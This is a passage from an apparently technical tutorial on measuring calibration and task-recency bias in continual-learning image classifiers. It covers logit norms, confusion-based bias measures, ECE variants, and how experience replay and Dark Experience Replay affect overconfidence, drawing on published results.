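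Yun and colleagues explain that forgetting lowers accuracy without lowering the gap to match. Large gaps are therefore a warning sign in a sequentially trained model, even though the latest task presumably has many of them and is better calibrated than earlier tasks. This can happen if much of the miscalibration comes from old images that the model gets wrong with a large gap. An average for the whole task can't show this, which is another reason to save every image's logits and label.

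The gap does not fully predict overconfidence either. When Yun and colleagues split the images with large gaps into a less confident and a more confident half, the best temperatures were 2.26 and 3.32, compared with 1.94 and 2.03 for the joint model. Nobody seems to have run the same test with the centred norm, so how well it would predict overconfidence is unknown.

### First and last domain on DN4IL

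The main published measurement of logit norms by task is a pair of plots by Jeeveswaran and colleagues. They trained models with a 200-image buffer, using experience replay (ER), DER++ (the version of Dark Experience Replay that also trains on the stored labels) and their own method, DARE, which gradually moves the features of new images into the region that the features of old images occupy. The plots have no dataset label, but they almost certainly use DN4IL, because the paper's other domain-by-domain analyses do.

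ER and DER++ had larger logits on the last domain than on the first. DARE's norms were more even, and smaller than DER++'s on the last domain. The second plot shows calibration error on the first domain, the last domain and all domains together. DARE had lower error than the other methods. The paper does not give the values behind either plot.

This agrees with the theory that forgotten domains lose their place in the part of the feature space that determines the logits, but it is weak evidence. The first domain consists of photographs and the last of a different kind of picture, and the comparison includes no jointly trained model to show how their norms would differ without sequential training. It also leaves out the first domain's norms from when the model had just learned it. DARE's more even result does suggest that the training method also affects the norms, since all three methods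 were compared on the same two domains.

Comparing absolute norms between methods is riskier. The caption describes DARE's smaller logits on recent images as less overconfident, but DARE uses different losses from DER++ and has two output layers, so the overall scale of its logits may differ for reasons unrelated to recency. Halving all of a model's logits would reduce its norms on the last domain but leave the relative imbalance between domains unchanged. The ratio of the norm on the last domain to the norm on the first is a fairer comparison.

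Differences in accuracy could explain the calibration plot more simply, and this cannot be ruled out from the norms. With this buffer size, final accuracy on DN4IL was 27.5% for ER, 35.7% for DER++ and 40.6% for DARE, compared with 59.9% for joint training. If ER and DARE had the same average confidence, DARE would be 13 percentage points less overconfident just because it was right more often. Average confidence and accuracy for each domain would be needed to show that the more even logits contributed.

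As of December 2026, no later work appears to have repeated the measurement on DN4IL or any other domain-incremental benchmark. The same paper also tests accuracy on iCIFAR-20, which groups the classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 broader ones and treats their subclasses as domains, but it shows no logit norms for that benchmark. The imbalance in norms is therefore a plausible finding from one benchmark, and its size on other benchmarks is unknown.

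### Which classes benefit

The logit norm doesn't show which class the model favours. A photograph of a cat can produce the same logit norm whether the model favours cat or cow. In class-incremental learning, where each class belongs to one task, the evaluator can also measure which tasks' classes the model favours.

The most direct measure is the share of old images that the model assigns to the latest task. Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, build a task confusion matrix, in which C_ij is the share of images from task *i* that the model assigns to any class of task *j*. Their latest task prediction bias (LTB) during task *t* averages the last column over the earlier tasks:

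LTB = (C_1t + C_2t + … + C_(t−1)t) / (t − 1)

With replay and an ordinary output layer, LTB rose over successive tasks. It stayed low under joint training, where the model could keep training on all the data so far, though the final confusion matrix still showed some bias towards the last task. The joint model's LTB is therefore a more realistic target than zero. Guessing at random among ten equal tasks would give an LTB of 10%.

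LTB can also help locate the bias. Łapacz and colleagues replaced the output layer with a rule that picks the class whose average features are closest to the image's, without changing the rest of the network. LTB fell to near the level of joint training, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks rose from 21.0% to 31.1%, so much of the bias must have been in the output layer.

Normalised task probabilities cover all tasks at once. Bhat and colleagues run a test set with equal numbers of images from each task through the model, count how many predictions fall in each task's classes, and divide by the total. With five tasks, each share should be 20%. This also shows when a model neglects one particular old task, which LTB would miss. The two measures are closely related:

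latest task's share = ((t − 1) × LTB + r) / t

Here *r* is the share of the latest task's own images that the model assigns to that task. Huang and colleagues found that a model trained with experience replay assigned about 38% of all test images to the latest of ten tasks, which implies an LTB between 31% (if *r* is 100%) and 42% (if *r* is zero).

*Dual Cognitive Architecture* uses the same idea but averages the softmax probabilities instead of counting predictions, and the results can differ a lot. Suppose the animal classifier gives every image 40% for cow, 35% for cat, 15% for dog and 10% for horse. Counting assigns every prediction to the second task (cows and horses), while averaging gives each task exactly 50% and so shows no bias. Temperature also changes the averaged probabilities but not the counts, so counts are the safer choice for comparing models with different calibration.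 An evaluator should say which version a result uses.

A model can spread its predictions evenly across tasks and still be inaccurate, since random guessing would do the same. The full confusion matrix is more informative because it shows how the model classifies each task's images. For example, the matrices in *TriRE* (2023) for CIFAR-100, with five tasks and 200 stored images, show that ER and DER++ assign most images to the latest task.

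Comparing the output layer's weights for old and new classes can show where a bias comes from. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *New Insights on Relieving Task-Recency Bias for Online Class Incremental Learning*, tracked experience replay on CIFAR-100 with 5,000 stored images and a single pass over the data. The average output weight (including the bias term) and the average logit were both much larger for new classes than for old ones, and both differences grew as tasks accumulated.

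Some of that growth may be arithmetic. If the output weights of all classes seen so far keep a constant sum, as they do under plain gradient descent, then for every unit the average old class loses, the average new class gains one unit in the second task and nine in the tenth. The difference can therefore widen late in the sequence even if each old class loses no more than before.

Average weights and weight norms measure different things. The weight vectors (3, 4) and (−3, −4) both have a norm of 5, but with non-negative features the first always raises its class's logit and the second always lowers it. A class whose logit training has pushed down strongly can therefore have a large weight norm, so both measures are worth reporting. The clearest test of average logits uses only images from old tasks, because new classes are never the correct answer for those images and so have no correct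 answers to raise their average.

Weight norms are still useful for finding classes whose logits are large on almost any image. Bhat and colleagues measured them for each task in SPARC, a method that gives every task its own small subnetwork. To make the tasks more comparable, they rescaled the output weights using the largest logits each task produced during training. This made accuracy more even across tasks than a correction based on the weights alone, so tasks with equal weight norms can apparently still differ in accuracy.

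Lin and colleagues find that the angles between features and weights are especially prone to recency bias, while the norms help preserve older knowledge. For example, an image from an old class may have a cosine of 0.6 with a new class's weight vector and only 0.5 with the correct one. If the old class's vector has length 2 and the new one's has length 1.5, the model still classifies the image correctly (ignoring biases), because 2 × 0.5 is more than 1.5 × 0.6. If all weight norms were forced to be equal, the model would wrongly choose the new class.

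None of these measures shows how much the bias lowers accuracy. In *What Must Replay Preserve?*, Deng, Ma and colleagues (2026) test each model before and after adding an offset to each task's logits. This can change which task the model favors, but not which class it ranks highest within a task. Any accuracy the offsets recover had been lost because the model favored some tasks over others.

In one experiment, rearranging the stored scores of the incorrect classes that the model had already learned when an image was saved lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points before the offset and 4.0 after it. Almost none of the loss therefore came from a preference for recent tasks, a conclusion that logit norms or task shares alone would not have established.

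## How to measure calibration error on earlier tasks

The logits and labels that the evaluator saves for the logit norms are also enough to measure calibration error.

### Expected calibration error

A single image cannot show whether 80% was the right confidence. The evaluator therefore sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, and compares average confidence with accuracy inside each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the differences, weighted by the size of the bins:

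ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total number of predictions, acc_b is the share of the bin's predictions that are correct, and conf_b is their average confidence. Li and colleagues use ten bins of equal width from 0 to 1.

Suppose the animal classifier's predictions on 200 photographs of cats and dogs fall into three of the ten bins:

| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Share of ECE |
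|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 40 | 0.55 | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.50 | +0.25 | 0.075 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 100 | 0.96 | 0.70 | +0.26 | 0.130 |

The ECE is 0.215, and it would be the same if every difference had the opposite sign and the model were underconfident. An evaluator should therefore also report the signed gap, which is average confidence minus accuracy over all the predictions. Here it is 0.815 − 0.62, or +0.195, so the model is overconfident.

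If the ECE and the signed gap have the same size, all the bins err in the same direction. If the ECE is much larger, the model is overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others.

### A row for every task and stage

Serra and Buettner write ece^(t,i) for the ECE on task *i* after training on task *t*. Accuracy and average confidence belong beside it for every such pair. Suppose the classifier goes on to learn sheep and goats as a third task, with these results (invented for illustration):

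| Trained up to | Tested on | Accuracy | Confidence | Signed gap (points) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | Task 1 | 95% | 96% | +1 | 2% |
| Task 2 | Task 1 | 60% | 82% | +22 | 22% |
| Task 2 | Task 2 | 93% | 96% | +3 | 4% |
| Task 3 | Task 1 | 35% | 74% | +39 | 39% |
| Task 3 | Task 2 | 55% | 80% | +25 | 25% |
| Task 3 | Task 3 | 92% | 96% | +4 | 4% |

The last three rows compare the tasks at the end of training. The three rows for task 1 track that task through the sequence. Its signed gap grew by 38 points because accuracy fell by 60 points and confidence fell by only 22.

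Joint training again gives a more realistic target than zero. On Split CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues measured an ECE of 14.60% for it.

The confidence column can be almost uninformative by itself. Yun and colleagues trained a model on 60 classes of CIFAR-100 and then on eight tasks of five classes each. At the end, the model's confidence was high on every task, but its accuracy varied widely.

Serra and Buettner also propose two measures for comparing a model before and after recalibration: the change in ECE on the latest task, and the largest change on any task. A positive value means that calibration got worse. Suppose recalibration lowers the ECE on three old tasks from 40% to 10% and raises it on the latest from 4% to 20%. Both measures are then +16 points, even though the average ECE over the four tasks drops from 31% to 12.5%.

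### Pooling the tasks

A single expected calibration error (ECE) computed over the test images from all tasks can hide overconfidence on earlier tasks. Suppose there are 100 images from an old task and 100 from a new one, and the model makes every prediction with a confidence of 0.8. It gets 50 of the old images and all of the new ones right. The ECE is 0.3 on the old task and 0.2 on the new one, but only 0.05 over all 200 images, because the model's overconfidence on the old task is partly canceled by its underconfidence on the new one.

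| Images | Confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old task | 0.80 | 0.50 | +0.30 | 0.30 |
| New task | 0.80 | 1.00 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Pooled | 0.80 | 0.75 | +0.05 | 0.05 |

The pooled ECE is low even though the model is badly calibrated on both tasks. All the images share a bin, so the two tasks' errors, which go in opposite directions, mostly cancel out.

With fixed bins, the pooled ECE is at most the average of the per-task ECEs, weighted by the number of images. This is because the pooled difference between confidence and accuracy in each bin is the weighted average of the tasks' differences, and the absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values. Li and colleagues found a pooled ECE of 72.44% for naive fine-tuning on Split CIFAR-100, so the average over the ten equally sized tasks must have been at least that high.

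If the model is overconfident on every task in every bin, pooling does no harm because no errors cancel. The risk of cancellation is greatest after recalibration with a single temperature, because a temperature high enough to help the old tasks can make the model underconfident on the new one, as in the table.

The pooled figure is useful to a user who sees only the model's confidence, but only when old and new images arrive in equal numbers. In that case, 75% of the answers given with 80% confidence will be right. As the proportion of old-task images increases, that share falls toward 50%.

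### How far ECE follows accuracy

The signed gap is the sum of the same bin differences as the ECE, but without the absolute values. It follows that:

|average confidence − accuracy| ≤ ECE

For any choice of bins, ECE is at least the gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy. On the first task of Split CIFAR-100, for example, the model of Yun and colleagues ended with a gap of 44 points, so its ECE there was at least 44%. This bound falls only if the model forgets less, becomes less confident, or both, and a lower ECE does not show which happened.

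Using experience replay on ImageNet, a dataset of 1,000 classes, Yun and colleagues found that increasing the buffer from 5,000 to 20,000 images raised accuracy from 32.86% to 49.52% and lowered ECE from 29.95% to 16.39%. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 63% with the small buffer and 66% with the large one, so the drop in ECE would have come entirely from higher accuracy.

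Jha, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *NPCL*, stored only five images on Split CIFAR-100. Experience replay got 9.44% accuracy with an ECE of 80%, and Dark Experience Replay got 8.96% accuracy with an ECE of 46%. At such low accuracy, nearly all of the calibration error must be overconfidence, so Dark Experience Replay had the lower ECE because it was less confident.

Better accuracy can also come with worse calibration. *SAMix* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) adds blends of pairs of images to the training data. For one of the paper's two methods, on Split CIFAR-10 with 200 stored images, this raised accuracy from 66.78% to 73.25% but also raised average ECE from 0.153 to 0.219. Confidence presumably rose even more than accuracy. Across both methods and three buffer sizes, ECE got worse in four of the six comparisons on this dataset but improved in all six on Split CIFAR-100.

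### Counting only overconfidence

Dang and colleagues also report an overconfidence error (OE), taken from earlier work on ordinary classifiers:

OE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × conf_b × max(conf_b − acc_b, 0)

Overconfidence error counts bins where the model is underconfident as zero and gives overconfidence more weight at high confidence. The paper introduces average ECE (AECE) and average overconfidence error (AOE) for continual learning, which are averages over all tasks after the model has trained on the last one.

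In the pooling example, the old task has an OE of 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24 and the new one has zero, so the AOE is 0.12, while the AECE is 0.25. An AOE far below the AECE suggests that much of the error is underconfidence. In the paper's Split CIFAR-100 results without replay during feature learning, blending lowered AECE from 0.133 to 0.106 and AOE from 0.029 to 0.005. Most of the remaining error was probably underconfidence.

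The weighting makes OE harder to interpret than the signed gap. An overconfidence of 30 points counts as 0.27 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.12 at 0.4, so subtracting OE from ECE does not give the amount of underconfidence. Both averages also include the latest task, which the evaluator should leave out or show separately when the question is about earlier tasks.

### Negative log-likelihood and the Brier score

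A model that guesses between two equally common classes, always with 50% confidence, has an ECE of zero. Two other measures penalise such guessing and don't need bins.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the cross-entropy loss computed on test images, −ln p(correct class), averaged over the images. The Brier score is the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer:

Brier = average over images of Σ_k (p_k − y_k)²

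Here y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The expected NLL and expected Brier score are both lowest when the model gives the true probabilities. The guessing model has an ECE of zero, an NLL of 0.69 and a Brier score of 0.5. A two-class model that is right 95% of the time, with 95% confidence, also has an ECE of zero, but its NLL is 0.20 and its Brier score is 0.095.

The cat photograph from the first section, which the classifier took for a cow with 86% confidence, has an NLL of 2.14 and a Brier score of 1.53. At temperature 2, the classifier still predicts cow, but with less confidence, and the NLL falls to 1.44 and the Brier score to 1.01.

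The Brier score and negative log-likelihood (NLL) differ most on confident mistakes. The Brier score of one image cannot exceed 2, while its NLL has no upper limit. An image has an NLL of 6.9 if the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.1%, and 11.5 if the probability is 0.001%. On a largely forgotten task, a few such images can dominate the average NLL.

Neither score isolates calibration, because forgetting raises both even if confidence falls along with accuracy. They are most useful for comparing versions of one model that give the same answers. When Yun and colleagues recalibrated a model with two temperatures instead of one, the average ECE dropped by a quarter, from 6.03% to 4.49%, but the Brier score dropped only from 0.570 to 0.556. The Brier score changed less because most of it came from errors that a change of temperature could not remove.

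### Bins and small test sets

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.82, of which 92% are right, and 100 with confidence 0.98, of which 88% are right. With five equal-width bins, all 200 predictions fall in the bin from 0.8 to 1, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so the ECE is zero. With ten bins, the two groups fall in separate bins and the ECE is 0.10. Splitting a bin can never lower the ECE, for the same reason that pooling tasks can never raise it.

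Researchers should fix the number of bins in advance and use the same number for every method. Dang and colleagues included the number of bins in their hyperparameter search, trying 5, 10 and 15 and choosing 15. Tuning the number of bins changes the measurement without changing the model, and it makes their values hard to compare with the more common ten-bin results.

Equal-width bins also fill unevenly. A confident model may have most of its predictions between 0.9 and 1, where a single bin groups 91% with 99.9%. Adaptive ECE sets the edges so that every bin holds the same number of predictions. This gives more detail where predictions are concentrated, but each task then has its own edges, so the rule about pooling no longer holds exactly.

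Small test sets inflate ECE. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, the accuracy in each bin will differ from the confidence by chance, and because ECE takes absolute values, these differences add up instead of cancelling. If the confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 1 over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model has an expected ECE of about 1% with 10,000 test images, 3% with 1,000 and 10% with 100. Split CIFAR-100 has 10,000 test images in total but only 1,000 for each of its ten tasks. Averaging the per-task values does not remove the bias, because each is biased upwards.

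The excess also differs between tasks. Chance differences between accuracy and confidence are largest when accuracy is near 50%. If all the confidences are near 95%, as they might be on the latest task, the expected ECE from chance alone with 1,000 images is only about 0.5%. An old task with confidences spread across the whole range could have an ECE two or three points higher than the latest task even if the model is no worse calibrated on it.

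A simulation can estimate the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences would get. The evaluator treats each prediction's confidence as its true chance of being right, draws random outcomes, and computes the ECE, then repeats this a few hundred times and averages the results. Chance does not inflate the signed gap on average, because differences in opposite directions cancel out. With 1,000 images, the gap's standard error is usually about 1.5 percentage points.

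### What AECE stands for

The abbreviation AECE has two unrelated meanings in this literature. Papers also differ in what they average:

| Source | AECE means | Averaged over |
|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | adaptive ECE | tasks |
| Yun and colleagues | adaptive ECE | training stages |
| Serra and Buettner | average ECE, ten equal-width bins | tasks, after the last stage |
| Dang and colleagues | average ECE, 15 equal-width bins | tasks, after the last stage |

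Stage-averaged ECE is the mean of the pooled ECEs computed after each training stage on all classes seen so far. It weights the early stages, when there is little to forget, as much as the last one, so it is usually lower than the ECE at the end of training. Pooling can also hide errors, because overconfidence on one task can offset underconfidence on another.

Static calibration error (SCE) uses the probabilities of all classes, not only the predicted one, and divides by the number of classes. Before recalibration, Yun and colleagues found an ECE of about 28% on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but an SCE of 8.83% on CIFAR-10 and 1.35% on CIFAR-100. In class-incremental learning, SCE can therefore fall from stage to stage just because the number of classes grows.

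An evaluation should report the formula, the number of bins and the order of averaging beside its results, because papers can use the same name for different measures. Jha and colleagues report an "adaptive calibration error" between 0.94 and 0.95 for all four methods on Split CIFAR-100, while the methods' ECE ranges from 0.20 to 0.65. The usual measure of that name averages over classes as well as bins and cannot exceed 0.02 with 100 classes, so they must have computed something else.

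### High confidence on the last task, low temperature

Serra and Buettner tested which tasks need the most confidence correction. At the end of training, they fitted a separate temperature to each task, using that task's validation images. A deployed model could not do this, because it would not know which task an image came from. The best temperature fluctuated over the earlier tasks and was lower for the most recent ones, even though average confidence was clearly highest on the last task.

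This combination makes sense once accuracy is taken into account. Consider a task with two classes, where the difference δ between the two logits is the same for every image. NLL is lowest when confidence equals accuracy, so for an accuracy *a* above 50% the best temperature is:

T = δ / ln(a / (1 − a))

If the model has 95% confidence and 92% accuracy on the latest task, δ is 2.94 and the best temperature is 1.2. If it has 85% confidence and 60% accuracy on an earlier task, δ is 1.73 but the best temperature is 4.3. The earlier task has smaller logits but needs a much larger correction because so many of the model's answers are wrong. A high best temperature on a task with modest confidence therefore indicates severe overconfidence.

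The same temperature, however, changes different confidences by different amounts. With two classes, a temperature of 2 lowers a confidence of 99.9% by 3 percentage points and one of 80% by 13. The task with the lower best temperature can therefore have the larger signed gap. That is unlikely here, because Yun and colleagues measured the gap between confidence and accuracy directly after all ten tasks of Split CIFAR-100 and found that it was generally larger on earlier tasks than on new ones.

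### Forgotten tasks also become more uncertain

Jha and colleagues measured uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities, −Σ p_k ln p_k. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Their model, NPCL, has a separate module for each task and uses the module whose prediction has the lowest entropy. On Split CIFAR-100, later tasks had higher accuracy and lower entropy than early ones, though this result comes from a single run.

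They also compared each task's results at the end of training with its results just after the model learned it. They used two domain-incremental benchmarks of 20 tasks each, made by scrambling or rotating handwritten digits. Tasks that lost more accuracy also gained more entropy.

Entropy can be computed without labels, so a developer could monitor it after deployment and suspect forgetting if it rose on familiar kinds of images. But a rise would not show whether the model's confidence had fallen as far as its accuracy.

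## What standard replay changes

Experience replay lowers calibration error mostly by raising accuracy, while the model's confidence stays about as high as before. Dark Experience Replay can also lower confidence, because it trains the model to reproduce its earlier logits.

### The algorithms

Each training step of plain experience replay (ER) combines a batch of current images with a batch from the buffer. In the version Huang and colleagues describe, the program averages the loss over both batches and updates the buffer after every step, not only at the end of a task.

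Many programs use reservoir sampling for these buffer updates. The first M images fill the buffer. After that, the *n*th image of the stream enters the buffer with probability M/n and replaces a stored image chosen at random. With a 500-image buffer, for example, the 10,000th image has a 5% chance of being stored. The method doesn't require task boundaries or the length of the stream in advance.

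Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, introduced Dark Experience Replay (DER), which stores the model's logits with each image instead of the label. Their second version, DER++, stores both. Its loss has three terms:

loss = CE(current images) + α × ‖z − z′‖² + β × CE(stored images)

CE is the cross-entropy loss, and the first term is the same as in naive fine-tuning. In the second term, z′ is the logit vector saved with a stored image and z is the one the model now outputs for that image, so the term is zero only if no logit has changed. The third term is ER's loss on the stored labels, and DER++ computes it on a separately drawn batch. Setting β to zero turns DER++ into DER. Buzzega and colleagues found that α = β = 0.5 worked reliably.

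The effect of a given α depends on how the code computes the distance. Deng and colleagues divide the squared distance by the number of classes, so on CIFAR-100 the same α gives a matching term one hundredth as large as the formula above does.

Buzzega and colleagues matched logits rather than probabilities because softmax loses information. For example, adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only logit matching constrains the logits' overall level.

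The program saves an image's logits when the image enters the buffer, which can happen at any point during a task. Many of the saved logits therefore come from a model that had not finished learning the task. Buzzega and colleagues report that this did not hurt accuracy and helped calibration. A likely reason is that logits keep growing during training, so those saved midway are smaller than those at the end.

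Saving logits early can also preserve the model's mistakes. When training switches from cats and dogs to cows and horses, the model may still classify the first cows as cats, and DER would then train it to repeat those mistakes. Buzzega and colleagues added the label term in DER++ to counteract this.

### How matching limits the size of old logits

Suppose the buffer holds a photograph of a cat, saved with logits of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and −1 each for cow and horse. The table shows the two buffer terms for these logits and for two ways in which they could change later, with α = 0.5 and before multiplying the label loss by β:

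| Current logits (cat, dog, cow, horse) | Probability of cat | Label loss | Matching term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, −1, −1 (as saved) | 85% | 0.16 | 0 |
| 6, 2, −2, −2 (all doubled) | 98% | 0.02 | 6 |
| 3, 1, 2, −1 (cow has risen) | 66% | 0.42 | 4.5 |

Doubling the logits reduces the label loss, so ER pushes the logits to grow. In DER++ with β = 0.5, doubling them lowers the label term by 0.07 but raises the matching term by 6. If all the logits are scaled by the same factor, the sum of the two terms is lowest when the logits are about 1.4% larger than the saved ones.

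In the last row, training on cows has raised the cow logit for this photograph. Both terms push it back down, but the matching term pushes much harder. Its gradient on the cow logit is 2α times the change in the logit, or 3, while the label term's gradient is β times the probability of cow, or 0.12. The label term's gradient also shrinks as the probability of cow falls, even if the cow logit is still well above its saved value.

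Matching therefore counteracts both the growth of old logits and the rise of new classes on old images. It does so directly only for the stored images, so its effect on calibration has to be measured on unseen ones. Buzzega and colleagues plotted the expected calibration error (ECE) on Tiny-ImageNet with 500 stored images. DER and DER++ had lower ECE than both ER and FDR, a related method that saves the model's outputs only at the end of each task. The paper gives no exact ECE values. DER and DER++ were also nearly twice as accurate as the other two methods.

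### Results on four benchmarks

Li and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of calibration in continual learning. Besides Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-100, they used EuroSAT, which consists of satellite images of ten types of land split into five tasks, and a domain-incremental benchmark built from Atari games. They trained every model with three random seeds and computed ECE with ten bins at the end of training, on the test images of all tasks. Each cell gives accuracy and then ECE, in percent:

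| Benchmark | Naive fine-tuning | ER | DER++ | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 19.9 / 70.3 | 91.0 / 3.8 | 92.7 / 2.0 | 93.0 / 4.5 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 7.9 / 72.4 | 40.4 / 38.4 | 35.2 / 36.5 | 64.4 / 14.6 |
| EuroSAT | 19.8 / 76.6 | 80.6 / 11.1 | 77.4 / 11.3 | 91.5 / 4.5 |
| Atari | 20.6 / 34.6 | 29.3 / 48.9 | 32.4 / 12.5 | 55.1 / 2.2 |

On the three class-incremental benchmarks, both replay methods greatly reduced ECE. On MNIST they even had a lower ECE than joint training.

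Higher accuracy explains most of the improvement in ECE on Split CIFAR-100. A model's average confidence can be at most its accuracy plus its ECE, which is 80% for naive fine-tuning and 79% for both ER and joint training. The three models were probably about equally confident, although their accuracy ranged from 8% to 64%.

DER++ had a sum of 72%, so it was probably less confident than ER, but it was also less accurate. Its ECE was 2 percentage points lower, well within the variation between seeds (the standard deviation was 6 points for ER and 4 for DER++). DER++ showed no advantage on EuroSAT either.

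This result is weaker than the theory suggests, and the weights of the loss terms may be one reason. Li and colleagues tuned these weights, α and β, separately for each benchmark. The label term had four times the weight of the matching term on CIFAR-100 and five times on EuroSAT. On Atari, where the weights were equal, DER++ had a far lower ECE than ER. The four benchmarks differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that the weights made the difference.

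### The Atari exception

On Atari, ER was 9 points more accurate than naive fine-tuning, but its ECE was 14 points higher, a gap well outside the variation between seeds. By the same calculation as before, ER's average confidence was probably about 78%, compared with at most 55% for naive fine-tuning and 45% for DER++, so replay raised confidence by more than 20 points.

The benchmark has five tasks, one each for the games VideoPinball, Boxing, Breakout, StarGunner and Atlantis. Each task contains 200,000 short sequences of four frames, and the model must predict the action a trained game-playing agent chose. The possible actions are the same in every game, but some games never use certain actions, and the frequency of the others varies from game to game.

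Li and colleagues do not explain the exception. Memorisation is a plausible cause, because during the last game the buffer's 4,000 sequences were only about 0.6% of the training data from the earlier games. On Split CIFAR-100, a buffer of the same size held about 11% of the earlier images. If each step replayed as many stored samples as current ones, the model trained on each stored sequence up to 4,000 times per game, compared with 50 times per task for each stored CIFAR-100 image.

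The actions were also hard to predict. Even joint training reached only 55% accuracy, and its low ECE means that its confidence reflected this uncertainty. Many frames probably allow several reasonable actions. When a model trains thousands of times on one such frame, the label loss pushes its confidence in the recorded action towards 100%, even though the agent might have acted differently in a nearly identical frame. The logits that DER++ saves can still divide the probability among several actions, so matching them preserves some of the uncertainty.

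One test of this explanation would be to compare confidence on stored and unseen sequences from the same games. Another would be to repeat the experiment with a much larger buffer, which should sharply reduce ER's ECE if the explanation is right. The exception shows that ER can make calibration worse, but one benchmark is not enough to say that it usually does so in domain-incremental learning.

### Larger buffers

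Liu and colleagues report ER and DER as baselines for their own method, with two buffer sizes on each of three datasets. All values are percentages averaged over five seeds. As before, average confidence is at most the sum of accuracy and ECE.

| Dataset and stored images | ER accuracy | ER ECE | ER sum | DER accuracy | DER ECE | DER sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 200 | 44.5 | 45.5 | 90.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 87.8 |
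| CIFAR-10, 500 | 58.8 | 32.7 | 91.5 | 68.7 | 16.2 | 84.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 500 | 23.4 | 64.6 | 88.0 | 34.8 | 24.8 | 59.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 2,000 | 40.5 | 45.6 | 86.1 | 50.1 | 10.8 | 60.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 500 | 10.1 | 67.5 | 77.6 | 15.1 | 22.8 | 37.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 4,000 | 25.1 | 51.4 | 76.5 | 20.4 | 10.5 | 30.9 |

A larger buffer lowered ECE in every case. For ER, ECE fell by almost as much as accuracy rose. On CIFAR-100, going from 500 to 2,000 stored images added 17 points of accuracy and removed 19 points of ECE, so confidence hardly changed. The ImageNet results of Yun and colleagues, described earlier, follow the same pattern. Enlarging an ER buffer should therefore make a model more accurate without making it much less confident.

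DER had a much lower ECE than ER, and on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy explains only a small part of the difference. With 500 stored CIFAR-100 images, DER's ECE was 40 points lower while its accuracy was only 11 points higher, so most of the advantage must have come from lower confidence. With 4,000 stored Tiny-ImageNet images, DER's ECE was 41 points lower even though it was 5 points less accurate than ER. This result is the clearest evidence that matching logits reduces overconfidence in ways other than preventing forgetting.

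On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the two methods were about equally confident with 200 stored images, and DER's advantage came almost entirely from its higher accuracy. Each CIFAR-10 task has only two classes and models learn it almost perfectly, so the saved logits probably correspond to high confidence. Training the model to match them would then keep its confidence high even after it has forgotten how to classify unseen images.

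Part of the difference between the methods may also come from their learning rates. Liu and colleagues took these from earlier papers, which used 0.1 for ER and 0.03 for DER. The higher rate could make ER's logits grow faster, and the results in the table don't separate this from the effect of matching. The comparison also leaves out DER++, whose label term probably raises confidence again.

### Why unseen old images stay overconfident

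Hwang and colleagues found that accuracy on stored images is nearly perfect, which explains why replay leaves so much overconfidence. Once a model has memorised a stored photo of a cat and classifies it with 99.9% confidence, the gradient on the cat logit is only 0.001. The photo then barely changes the weights, even if the model misclassifies most other cats.

The training loss can't penalise confidence on old images outside the replay buffer. High confidence increases the loss only on images the model gets wrong, and it gets hardly any of the stored images wrong. Larger logits still slightly reduce the loss on the stored images and most of the current ones, so training keeps favouring higher confidence while accuracy on unseen old images falls.

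The problem grows with the number of tasks. In Hwang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment with ER and 2,000 stored images, the difference in accuracy between the new task and the old ones was 38 points after the fifth task and 60 after the tenth. As tasks are added, a buffer of fixed size holds fewer images per class, so the model can memorise them more easily and they cover less of the variation within each class.

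Hwang and colleagues found the same near-perfect accuracy on stored images in a model that adds a new feature extractor for each task. This model preserves old knowledge much better than ER, so memorisation is not limited to models with severe forgetting.

Saved logits make memorisation less harmful, because a model that reproduces them perfectly is only as confident on the stored images as it was when they were saved. Logits also contain more information than labels, such as how much an image of a cat resembles a dog. Buzzega and colleagues trained networks from scratch on only the buffers left by different methods, and the networks trained on DER's buffer were the most accurate on test images. The difference was largest for small buffers.

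### Which of the saved logits matter

DER saves a score for every class, including classes the model has not yet seen. Deng and colleagues tested whether these scores are useful by changing some of them during replay. They ran their main experiments with DER++ on Split CIFAR-100, using 500 stored images and 20 seeds. For each seed, the compared models had the same class order, starting weights and data order.

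Consider a stored photograph of a tiger, saved when the model knew tigers, wolves, foxes and motorcycles but not cups or butterflies. After the model has learned cups and butterflies, DER++ still holds their scores on the tiger photograph near the saved values. Deng and colleagues tried several replacements for the scores of such later classes:

| Treatment of later classes' scores | Final accuracy |
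|---|---|
| Match the saved scores | 37.6% |
| Match each image's average over those scores | 37.3% |
| Stop matching them | 22.5% |

Removing the matching lowered performance by 15 points, but replacing the individual scores with their average barely lowered it. Even a constant of −2 or −4 for every image and class came within one percentage point of the saved scores. So the scores for cups and butterflies contain little useful information about the tiger. Matching them helps because it keeps those classes from getting high scores on old images.

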